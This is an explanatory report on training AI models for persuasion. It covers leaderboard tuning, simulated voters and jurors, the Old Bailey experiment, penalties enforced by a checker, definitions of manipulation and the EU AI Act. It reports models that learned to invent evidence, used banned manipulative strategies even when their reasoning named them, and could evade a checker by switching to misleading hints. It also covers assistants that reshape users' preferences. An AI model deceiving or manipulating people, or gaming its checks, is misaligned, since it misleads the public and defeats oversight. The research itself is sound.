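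Companies want a high place in the ranking, so they have a reason to train for these votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. This version wrote long, chatty answers with plenty of emojis, and it came second. Meta released a different version to the public, which came in around 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model it entered was customised.

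In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that adding data from the site to a model's training roughly doubled its win rate on a test with questions similar to the site's. The result shows that a model can learn what tends to win on the site, but it doesn't directly measure people's votes because an AI judge stood in for the voters.

The site's operators found that longer answers and heavier formatting attract votes, and they introduced rankings that adjust for both. These rankings correct only for influences that someone has thought to measure, and a model trained on votes can pick up others. Even a perfectly adjusted ranking would measure how much people like an answer rather than whether it changes their minds.

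### Was Barnes right that feedback is plentiful?

Barnes predicted in 2021 that feedback on persuasion would be easy to collect, and for clicks she was right. AdLlama's training drew on about 5.5 million pieces of ad text, each with at least 2,000 views, which implies at least 11 billion views in total. Data on opinions are much scarcer, but the *levers* study got a clear improvement from fewer than 60,000 chats, less than 0.2% of the 30 million that Barnes thought $100 million could buy.

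She also worried that companies could build persuasive AI by accident, and the *levers* study contains a possible example. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the reward model gave the open models. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference in enough detail for outsiders to know the cause, and nothing in the study suggests that the company intended to make the model more persuasive. If ordinary product training can make models more persuasive, a shortage of data on persuasion will do little to prevent it.

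The evidence is weaker for the kind of influence that concerned her most. AdLlama's reward came from clicks, the withdrawn GPT-4o update's reward came partly from approval, and the *levers* reward model's signal came from opinions people stated minutes after a conversation. None of these signals depended on what people believed a month later, and as we have seen, the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures.

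Training on lasting changes in opinion would cost more, but a large company could probably afford it. If only 36% to 42% of an effect remains after a month, and differences between replies shrink in the same proportion, a developer would need roughly six to eight times as many conversations to detect those differences as reliably. That is 320,000 to 430,000 conversations, or $1 million to $1.5 million at Barnes's rate, plus the cost of the second survey. Barnes's claim that a delayed reward is practical therefore looks reasonable for opinions. However, some participants may not return for the second survey, and those who do may not vote the way they answer.

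## Training on simulated voters and audiences

Waiting a month to find out whether each conversation had a lasting effect could cost a developer over a million dollars, whereas a language model simulating a voter answers within seconds. Each answer responds to a single message, so the developer knows which message earned the reward. The developer can also return the simulated voter to the same starting point and try a different message.

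In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained a small model on a simulated listener using five graphics cards. Each of the 200 training steps took about 400 seconds, so a full run lasted about 22 hours. The *levers* reward model, by contrast, required over 56,000 conversations with people.

Simulation makes feedback frequent, prompt and attributable. The accuracy of that feedback is much less certain, and a model may be able to raise its score without getting better at persuading people.

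### Rewards from a simulated listener

In the experiment by Han and colleagues, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) argued with a larger one, Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model's instructions told it to start out opposed to a claim. After each exchange, it rated its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. The two ratings combine into a score S, from 0 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support. When a message raises the score, its main reward is

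reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before)

This is the share of the remaining distance to full support that the message covered. A message that moves S from 0.25 to 0.5 scores 0.33, while one that moves it from 0.75 to 1 scores 1, although both raise it by 0.25. Han and colleagues chose this formula because they think it is harder to increase agreement that is already high. A campaign that used it would train its model to focus more on winning over people who nearly agree than on people like Carla. That would be a poor choice if those who nearly agree were going to vote Yes anyway.

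Han and colleagues also had the model list likely objections to the claim before each message, and had a small separate program predict how strongly the listener held each one. These aids helped the small model only after reinforcement learning had taught it to use them.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used a simpler reward. The listener picks one of seven stances, from strong opposition to strong support, and the persuader's reward increases the further the listener moves towards its side. The design comes from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory that studies how someone who controls what information to reveal can influence a listener who reasons correctly from it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the persuader, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the listener.

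### Whether the gains carry over to other listeners

A model trained on one listener may learn that listener's quirks, so both teams tested their trained models on listeners not used in training. The table shows how many points out of 100 Han and colleagues' persuaders moved each listener, averaged over three sets of topics.

| Persuader | Simulated listener | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with both aids |
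|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Qwen2.5 (the practice partner) | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.1 | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 (the practice partner) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

The persuader built on Llama improved with every listener. The one built on Qwen improved with two of them, but ordinary reinforcement learning made it less persuasive to Phi-4 than before training, and the aids only returned it to its starting level. The training reward rose steadily, so a developer who watched only that would have missed the decline.

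In Cheng and You's three-round conversations, training raised the average shift with the practice partner from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. The better of their two training methods raised it from 1.34 to 1.67 with a Mistral model as the listener, and from 0.80 to 0.87 with a Qwen model. Cheng and You reasonably take this as a sign that the persuader didn't simply learn to exploit one listener, although the gain with Qwen was small.

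Before any training, the persuader moved Mistral by 1.34 points and Llama by 0.21, so switching the listener changed the result far more than training the persuader did. A campaign can therefore learn very little from the size of a simulated effect about how far a real audience would move. Success with several simulated listeners is also weaker evidence than it seems, because language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes about people.

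### Simulated voters choosing between messages

A developer can avoid some of this trouble by asking simulated voters which of two messages they prefer, since a very persuadable voter and a very stubborn one might still agree on which is better. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this for sales pitches, social media posts and election campaigns. For the elections, they gave a model the biography of a real congressional candidate and had it write two campaign statements. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 voters, each with a different life story, who commented on both statements and chose one.

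El and Zou trained the model on whichever statement most voters preferred and discarded the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments. Neither version is strictly reinforcement learning, because the model imitates the winning statements and gets no score for its own attempts.

Imitating successful conversations barely helped in the *levers* study, where a participant's opinion could rise for reasons unrelated to what the AI wrote. In El and Zou's study, the same 20 simulated voters compared both statements, so differences between voters couldn't decide the winner. This may be why imitation worked better there, although El and Zou also measured success with simulated voters, not real ones.

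They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 1,024 candidates and tested them on another 1,024. The table shows how often simulated voters preferred a trained model's statement to the untrained model's for the same candidate. GPT-4o judged whether each statement contained disinformation or populist rhetoric.

| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Statements with disinformation | Statements with populist rhetoric |
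|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.70% | 26.69% |
| Qwen, winning statements | 52.41% | 6.97% | 30.01% |
| Qwen, winning statements and comments | 53.04% | 7.23% | 29.87% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.08% | 23.02% |
| Llama, winning statements | 54.16% | 6.41% | 24.45% |
| Llama, winning statements and comments | 54.87% | 6.41% | 24.97% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share coincided with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. The version of Llama that gained 4.9 points produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. The increases in the abstract came from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.41 points.

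The percentages are also relative. Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation is a rise from 5.70% to 6.97% of statements, or about 13 more statements out of 1,024. A difference of that size could be due to chance, but that is less likely because the rate rose by a similar amount in all four trained models.

Results from a second set of simulated voters give more reason for doubt. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by a life story. The trained models won slightly more often than before. Populist rhetoric increased by an average of 19.3%, but disinformation didn't increase on average. Training therefore made the models more populist with both sets of voters, but whether it made them less truthful depended on how El and Zou described the voters.

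The term "vote share" overstates what the voters decided. They chose between two statements for the same candidate, with no opponent or rival party, so a statement that wins 55% of these comparisons might not change any votes in a general election.

El and Zou checked only their sales results with human participants. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama model and one from the model trained on winning pitches and comments, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), compared with 55.9% for the simulated customers.

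The match is impressive, but with 925 choices the true figure for people could be anywhere from about 53% to 59%. The test also covered only one model and one kind of training, and nobody spent any money. It shows that what a model learns from simulated customers can carry over to people's stated preferences about gadgets. Voters reading a campaign statement have stronger loyalties and may already know something about the candidate. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, so training on people might produce less disinformation.

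AI companies can also restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job because the data concerned elections. They report no comparable restriction on sales or social media. A campaign could avoid the restriction by using an open model, as El and Zou did for their main results.

### The Old Bailey experiment

It's hard to measure dishonesty in a campaign statement because somebody has to decide what the truth is. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial comes with a fixed list of evidence. If a model playing the prosecutor mentions a witness or an object that isn't on the list or in the description of the charge, the model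 has made it up.

Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 1,121 trials and kept 100 for testing. The prosecutor addressed a simulated juror three times, and after each speech the juror gave the probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%, with instructions to demand overwhelming evidence. The reward was

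reward = juror's final belief − juror's starting belief

plus a small bonus for writing in the right format. It didn't depend on whether the defendant was guilty.

Before training, the smaller prosecutor model raised the stubborn juror's belief in guilt by 49 percentage points, and the larger one raised it by 37. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 86 points, from 10% to about 96%.

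Many of the trained models' claims to the juror were false. When the model trained with the stubborn juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every trial contained at least one, compared with 73% of trials when the model trained with the neutral juror. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained model cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the court's records end decades before surveillance video existed.

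Wei and colleagues also counted how many of 11 manipulative strategies appeared in each trial. These included inventing or misdescribing evidence, telling the juror what they ought to believe, and misstating the burden of proof. The average number of different strategies per trial rose by more than 25%. The prosecutors also invented more claims in two tasks they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

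These results came from rewarding persuasion alone. Nobody told the models to lie, and the prosecutor's instructions included the sentence "Be honest about what you present."

The juror had different instructions, however, which made lying unusually effective. They said that the prosecutor might hold back some of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor revealed would always be true. A juror who follows these instructions has to accept the surveillance video. No defence lawyer was there to object, and the juror couldn't see the list of evidence. The experiment is good evidence that a model will learn to invent facts if its listener must believe them, but it can't show how much a model would invent if its listeners were suspicious.

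Some voters are in a position similar to the juror's. Few people who receive a text about the library's budget will look up the figures, and some will assume that a campaign wouldn't dare to make them up. But rival campaigns and local newspapers can check the figures, and voters often distrust political messages from the start.

### Mistakes and lies

An invented claim may be a lie or a mistake. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected some of the prosecutors' false claims and asked the models whether each one was true of the case. They asked in two ways, as a separate question and in the middle of the trial, just before the point where the model had made the claim.

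Models accepted more false claims as true when the question came in the middle of the trial. As training went on, they also got worse at spotting the same false claims, even though claims from later in training were easier to spot. Some of the invented claims therefore seem to be mistakes. Training for persuasion does not reward a model for keeping track of what is on the evidence list, and it may erode the model's ability to do so.

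Honest arguments could also have earned a good reward. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 simulated conversations, adjusting for how easy each case was to win. The strategies most closely associated with a high final belief included inventing evidence, misdescribing evidence and telling the juror what to believe, but also some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on which kind the model used, so the model could use whichever strategies were easiest to discover. These are only associations, since a model may use several strategies in the same speech.

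### Attempts to stop the invention

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies with the stubborn juror. They first gave the model a list of 31 permitted strategies and the 11 manipulative ones, and told it never to use the latter. The second remedy added training on 614 conversations free of manipulation, written either by the model itself or by GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable OpenAI model.

The third remedy subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each of the 11 strategies it used in a trial, as judged by another model. The juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9 from a starting point of 10%, so using three strategies would cancel the reward for even fully convincing the juror.

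| Remedy | When measured | Fall in manipulative strategies, smaller model | Fall in manipulative strategies, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of strategies | before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| List and the model's own clean conversations | before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| List and GPT-5.4-mini's clean conversations | before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
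| List and penalty | after 200 training steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| List, GPT-5.4-mini's clean conversations and penalty | after 200 training steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

The list and the clean conversations helped at first, but most of the benefit disappeared once the models trained for persuasion without a penalty. Models that learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest than the others. The models' written reasoning sometimes included a correct account of which strategies they weren't allowed to use, but they used those strategies anyway.

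The penalty worked much better, but it made the models less persuasive. With both the list and the penalty, the shift in the juror's belief grew by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger one. With neither, it had grown by about three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger one. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's conversations recovered part of the loss, raising the gains to 31.0% for the smaller model and 48.5% for the larger one. In Wei and colleagues' tests, these models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did.

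The penalty mostly removed pressure on the juror and was less effective against distorted facts. This may be partly because a prosecutor lost 0.3 for inventing evidence, however many items it invented. A penalty for each false claim would discourage it from adding more.

Wei and colleagues' last remedy was to train the models to recognise invented claims. The models became almost perfect at this, but without a penalty they used about as many manipulative strategies as before. Restoring their declining ability to tell true claims from false ones wasn't enough, and training also had to discourage them from including false claims.

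The checker model both imposed the penalties and measured the results, so a model trained with the penalty could have learned to fool it. Wei and colleagues had people review the checker's verdicts on 30 trials, some of them by models trained with the penalty, and the reviewers agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The reviewers saw the checker's answers first, which may have made them more likely to agree. The remedies ranked similarly when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror.

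A campaign could copy this method fairly easily. The texting firms in the 2026 midterms already supply their systems with approved material, which could serve as the list of evidence. The library campaign could write down everything it knows about the tax and penalise its model for using any figure that isn't on the list. Accepting a less persuasive model would be harder, especially if the No campaign didn't do the same.

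### Predicting opinions and predicting changes

All of these experiments depend on simulated people, who may accurately reflect what real people think but not what would change their minds.

Suppose the library campaign can choose between two simulations. The table compares real voters' support for the tax with each simulation's prediction, using invented figures.

| | Without a message | After a message about cost | After a message about children's reading |
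|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Simulation A | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Simulation B | 40% | 41% | 43% |

Simulation A is never wrong by more than two points, while Simulation B is always wrong by ten points in the same direction. A pollster would choose A, but A would train the model to write about cost, the weaker message, while B would correctly train it to write about reading. Training uses only the differences between messages, so an error that shifts every prediction equally does not affect it.

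This matters for synthetic polls, which ask simulated voters how they will vote. Comparing such a poll with the official results of November 2026 would test whether the simulation can predict opinion after the campaigns have finished. Simulation A would do well on this test and B would fail it. A synthetic poll could also succeed by relying on past results and ordinary polls, without any information about what changes people's minds. Even a perfect forecast of the midterms would therefore be weak evidence that a campaign could train a persuasive AI system on simulated voters.

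### Evidence from real experiments and real verdicts

The most encouraging evidence on predicting changes in survey responses comes from a 2024 manuscript by Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and Willer, which El and Zou summarise. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, comparable to the accuracy of human forecasters.

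This is a strong result, but it may not hold for a campaign choosing among similar messages. Suppose the real effects in those experiments typically varied by 5 points. A correlation of 0.85 would then correspond to prediction errors of about 3 points, and GPT-4 could pick the larger of two effects about 82% of the time. If the effects of a campaign's messages typically varied by only 1 point and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.3, and GPT-4 would pick the better message about 60% of the time.

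The errors might well be smaller in comparisons of similar messages, because some would affect both messages equally. But Cheng and You report a 2024 finding by Durmus and colleagues that a model's persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with people's judgements. Both results involve models that are now old, so current ones may do better at either task.

A simulated voter that is right 60% of the time could still be useful, since AdLlama's reward model was useful despite being right only 57% of the time. But that model was trained on real clicks, while a simulated voter may not have been trained on any record of what persuades people.

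Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make simulated listeners more realistic by specifying how they respond to evidence. The usual method describes who a listener is, such as a retired teacher who owns her home, and leaves the language model to guess how that person would react. Cheng and colleagues instead give the model a formula. One of them, Grether's model, works like this for a juror:

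odds of guilt after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

Suppose a juror starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the defendant is guilty, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears evidence that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. A perfect reasoner has α and β equal to 1 and ends up at 50%. With α still at 1, a juror with β at 0.5 underweights the evidence and reaches only 25%, while one with β at 2 overweights it and reaches 90%.

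Large models followed such formulas fairly well, but small ones needed extra training. Even the large models disagreed with each other. When told to reason perfectly and shown the prosecution's strongest evidence first, Llama 3.3 convicted 85% of defendants after the first round, while DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted 56%.

Cheng and colleagues found that persuaders that practised on jurors with different ways of reasoning changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than persuaders that practised only on perfect reasoners. The advantage held when the persuaders argued with GPT-5-mini, but the researchers didn't show that it would hold with people.

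The researchers compared their simulated judges with real ones, using 56,623 Old Bailey cases. They estimated two parameters, α and β, from each judge's verdicts and gave the estimates to a language model. With the stronger models, this raised the rate at which simulated verdicts matched real ones by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%, compared with describing the judge as a character. But the estimates came from the judges' verdicts, and campaigns have no such record for voters.

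A real verdict has the same limitation as a real vote, because nobody knows what the court would have decided after a different speech. Matching the verdicts shows that a simulation can predict decisions, but not that it can predict which speech would have changed them.

### Errors that more practice can't fix

Running more experiments on real voters reduces errors caused by chance, but repeating a simulation doesn't reduce the simulated voter's bias. If the simulated voter overrates messages about cost by 2.2 points, it will do so on every run. A million simulated conversations would then be no better for comparing those messages with others than one experiment on 2,000 real people, in which chance typically causes an error of about 2.2 points. Training on the simulated conversations would also do more harm than training on the experiment, because the model would keep moving towards the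 same mistake. Using several different models as voters would help, as long as they didn't all make that mistake.

False claims may persuade simulated listeners more than real ones. In the *levers* study, false claims didn't seem to persuade people, although the reward model slightly lowered the open models' accuracy. With the stubborn juror, inventing evidence was one of the strategies most closely associated with success. The juror was instructed to believe the prosecutor, which could explain the difference. But this also shows how a single line in a simulated listener's instructions can determine what a model learns.

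The other experiments included human checks, but most of these checks tested something narrower. Han and colleagues asked experts to read 100 conversations and guess how much the simulated listener agreed with the claim at the end. The guesses matched the listener's own rating 78% of the time. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations and concluded that their simulated listener changed its stance in reasonable ways. These checks show that a simulated listener's ratings fit the conversation, but a person who had the same conversation might have reacted quite differently.

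The most direct check is to have people judge the model before and after training, as El and Zou did with product descriptions. The library campaign could detect a one-point improvement on a 0–100 scale with about 3,400 residents, each rating the tax before and after talking to one version of the model. At Barnes's rate for ten-minute chats, this would cost about $11,000.

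## Why "more influence" is an incomplete objective

A test on 3,400 residents could show that training had made the library campaign's model one point more persuasive, but not whether the gain was desirable. The model might have gained that point by explaining the tax more clearly or by inventing a budget crisis.

Better data on votes wouldn't settle which messages training should reward. Suppose a campaign knew how every resident would vote after each message it might send, and after no message. It could rank its messages without error by the votes they won. But the top-ranked message might be a lie, and somebody would still have to decide whether to reward it.

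### What the simple objective leaves out

The simplest goal for a persuasive model is

influence = final belief − initial belief

Wei and colleagues define persuasiveness this way in their Old Bailey experiment. A model that moves Carla's support for the tax from 20 to 28 scores 8. The score doesn't depend on how long her new opinion lasts, whether it is based on anything true, how the model changed it, or whether she would endorse the change if she thought it over.

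Time is the easiest of these to add, because the campaign can survey people again later, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The message with the larger effect at first may not have the larger effect later. For example, a frightening message might raise support by 8 points at first but only 2 by election day, while a duller one raises it by 5 at first and 3 by election day. But a longer-lasting change isn't always better, since a false belief can do more harm the longer it lasts.

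To find out whether people's beliefs are true, the campaign has to ask them what they now believe and compare their answers with a record of the facts. Checking the model's claims isn't enough, because an accurate message can still mislead. If a message says the tax is $60 in its first year but omits that it doubles in the fifth, Elin may badly underestimate what she will pay. A short quiz on the facts would reveal this, and Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave voters such a quiz in their study of California's ballot measures.

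Finding out how the model changed someone's mind requires reading the conversation. Wei and colleagues used a checker model to do this, with a list of manipulative strategies that also includes rumours, threats and making the listener feel dependent. The checker can find only the strategies on the list, and Wei and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete.

Endorsement is harder to check. Jones and Bergen say that people who change their minds for good reasons understand how and why they did so, and therefore stand by their new beliefs. People who discover that someone has manipulated them feel "played". A campaign could test for endorsement by telling Carla afterwards what the model was trying to do, showing her the best opposing argument, and asking whether she still holds her new view and is content with how she came to it. Neither the Old Bailey reward nor the *levers* reward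 model included such a question. Her answer would also depend on how the interviewer explained things, because the explanation can itself persuade her.

### A minimum standard of conduct

A campaign could keep the simple goal and add a limit:

maximise (final belief − initial belief), subject to conduct ≥ a minimum standard

Wei and colleagues define acceptable persuasion by a minimum standard, but they trained their models with a penalty. A minimum standard rules out any message that violates it, however many votes the message would win, whereas a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty.

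Suppose an honest message raises support for the tax by 4 points, and a false one, claiming that the library closes tomorrow, raises it by 6. The campaign has to subtract more than 2 points from the false message's score for the honest one to score higher. If its checker catches only half of false messages, the average deduction is half the penalty, so the penalty has to be more than 4 points.

Checkers also penalise some honest messages by mistake, which makes honesty less rewarding. The penalty then has to exceed

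(shift from false message − shift from honest message) / (share of false messages caught − share of honest messages wrongly penalised)

| False messages caught | Honest messages wrongly penalised | Penalty must exceed | Honest message's average score at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 30% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | no penalty works | – |

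The last column matters because the model can do more than lie or argue honestly. Suppose it could also send a bland reminder that makes no factual claims, never sets off the checker, and raises support by 2 points. If the checker catches half of false messages and wrongly penalises 30% of honest ones, the false message scores best when the penalty is below 8, and the reminder scores best when it is above 8. The honest message never scores best, so any penalty the campaign chose would train the model either to lie or to stop offering facts.

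Even the 50% figure can be misleading. If the checker has an even chance of catching any lie, a large enough penalty works. But if it catches every invented number and misses every misleading hint, the model could switch to hints and keep all 6 points, however large the penalty.

The same reasoning applies to Wei and colleagues' penalty of 0.3. If their checker detected every manipulative strategy, using one would bring a net gain only if it raised the juror's belief in guilt by more than 30 percentage points. If the checker detected it half the time, a rise of more than 15 points would be enough.

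### Facts, forecasts and values

How often a checker makes mistakes depends heavily on what the model is arguing about. Researchers can make checking easy by choosing questions with known answers. For example, two models could debate what happened in a short story in front of a judge who hasn't read it. The experimenter has the story, so the reward can increase when the judge moves towards the right answer and decrease when the judge moves away from it.

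Wei and colleagues' house-selling and nutrition tasks have a similar advantage, because the researchers know the real values of the house's five features and which of the nutritionist's five facts are true. The Old Bailey trials have only part of this advantage, because the researchers know what evidence was available but not who committed the crime. If a witness lied, a model could use only the listed evidence and still help convict an innocent person.

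The library campaign might tell voters that the tax costs a typical household $60 a year, that the Eastside branch will close without it, and that no decent city would let that happen. The campaign can check the first claim against the tax schedule. The second is a forecast, and if the tax passes, nobody will find out whether the branch would have closed. The third is a value judgement, which no record could confirm.

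Jones and Bergen point out that people still dispute the truth of many claims and have changed their minds about others over time, so any checker works with a provisional idea of what is true, even for facts. Forecasts and values are a bigger problem for a campaign, because a checker that rejected everything it couldn't confirm would remove most of what elections are about. If the checker ignored forecasts, training would reward the model for putting its exaggerations there. At best, it could check whether the campaign has a reasonable basis for a forecast, such as a published budget estimate.

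### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Even a checker with access to every fact would need a definition of manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Appealing to emotion isn't automatically manipulative, because emotions are often relevant to a good decision.

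El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, focus on how a system persuades rather than the result. In many philosophical accounts, manipulation does some harm even when it ends well. Honest persuasion can also end badly, as when someone follows good advice about preparing a nutritious meal and serves it to a child with an allergy nobody knew about.

They concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who explains the proven benefits of exercise while also making a client ashamed of their body. The client may never know which of the two persuaded them.

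*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on this definition and suggests a more practical test: rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener checks it. The library campaign could ask whether its message would still persuade Elin after she looked up the tax schedule. The message that leaves out the doubling might well fail this test, even though every sentence in it is true.

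Researchers also disagree about particular techniques. Wei and colleagues count anchoring as acceptable. For example, a campaign might mention that households spend $400 a year on streaming services just before it mentions a $60 tax, so that the tax seems small. Anchoring relies on a well-known bias, so it could be manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. A model trained with one team's list could therefore earn full marks for a technique the other team would penalise.

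Definitions of manipulation also differ on whether it requires secrecy. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), manipulation typically means working towards a hidden goal that the person hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. By that standard, the AI in the British petition experiments came close to manipulation even when everything it wrote was accurate, because it concealed that it was seeking signatures. The same arguments from an AI that announced its purpose would be ordinary campaigning. El-Sayed and colleagues mention that at least one philosopher denies that manipulation has to be covert.

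Jones and Bergen suspect that there may often be no clear line, and give the selective use of facts as an example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, but it also covers persuasion that some readers might consider neutral or even beneficial.

Some tests count every large change of opinion, however it was produced. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) measures "persuasion and manipulation" together and treats a significant shift in opinion as a success for both. Lower scores count as safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 98.8% of the time and GPT-5.2 82.6%. On this test, a model that corrected somebody's mistake with good evidence would look as dangerous as one that lied to them. Training a model simply to have more influence also fails to distinguish between the two, but rewards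 both.

The line between manipulation and legitimate persuasion is blurred, but some cases are clear. The surveillance video that a model invented for an Old Bailey trial is manipulation under all of these definitions, and openly stating the full cost of a tax is not. A campaign could penalise only the clear cases of manipulation, but this would give its model an incentive to use tactics whose status is doubtful.

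### Honest arguments in enormous numbers

In *Sophistry on steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) defines persuasion more narrowly, so that it excludes manipulation. He asks what could be wrong with an AI system that offers only genuine arguments, and finds nothing irrational about changing your mind because of such an argument. He sees no general reason to trust a chatbot's arguments less than a person's, since humans also lie and make mistakes.

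He worries about the quantity of arguments. Only a few companies can build the most capable systems, and those systems can produce arguments far faster than people can. The companies could therefore dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments" without lying. If the Yes campaign sends each voter twenty true arguments and the No campaign can afford to send only one, each message passes the conduct test, but voters get a lopsided view of the tax. A checker that examines one conversation at a time can't detect this, because detecting it requires looking at everything a voter receives.

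McKenna relied on studies from 2023 and 2024 that found AI roughly as persuasive as humans. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found it more persuasive than professionals. But McKenna's argument doesn't depend on how persuasive AI is, and more persuasive AI would make the imbalance worse.

He also doubts that rules of conduct would end the political argument. Suppose health officials use AI to promote a new vaccine, under rules that require true claims and good intentions. People who distrust the vaccine will deny that the claims are true, and therefore that the officials have followed the rules. Opponents of the library campaign might similarly object to whoever wrote its checker's list. A panel could settle such disputes by majority vote, but the majority might be wrong.

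### The legal line in Europe

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

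The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI applies even when nobody intends to manipulate people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company might therefore be liable for a model that learned to deceive people because its training rewarded persuasion. But *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, from the legal blog Inside Privacy, explains that the distortion of people's behavior has to go beyond "lawful persuasion". Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that authorities have to assess each case individually and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

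The false message about the library closing tomorrow might not break this law. It is deceptive, but a court might not consider a $60 tax significant harm. It would also be hard to prove that the message changed any particular voter's decision, although a randomised experiment could show that it changed some voters' decisions.

The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. A developer therefore had no decided cases from which a checker could learn what the ban covers. For now, Article 5 sets an outer limit, and a campaign that wants an honest model needs a stricter standard.

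### When the AI changes what people want

Asking people whether they endorse a change does not reliably avoid these disputes about definitions, because the AI has already influenced the people answering.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It therefore calms her worries, and Alice ends up eating badly and truly content. If asked now, she would endorse what the assistant did, but the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

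In their second example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob rates each showing at −100 before he believes the theories and at +100 afterwards. Leaving him alone scores 0. Three showings total −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his new ones. If each showing is scored by his preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100, or +100, so a system trained this way would convert him. More data would not settle which total to use, because all three are calculated correctly from the same facts.

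Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons now and will love them later, and then many people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not be enough to determine which preferences should count.

Always using a person's original preferences doesn't work either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. An AI that served his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each.

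| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is fine if it leaves the person content |
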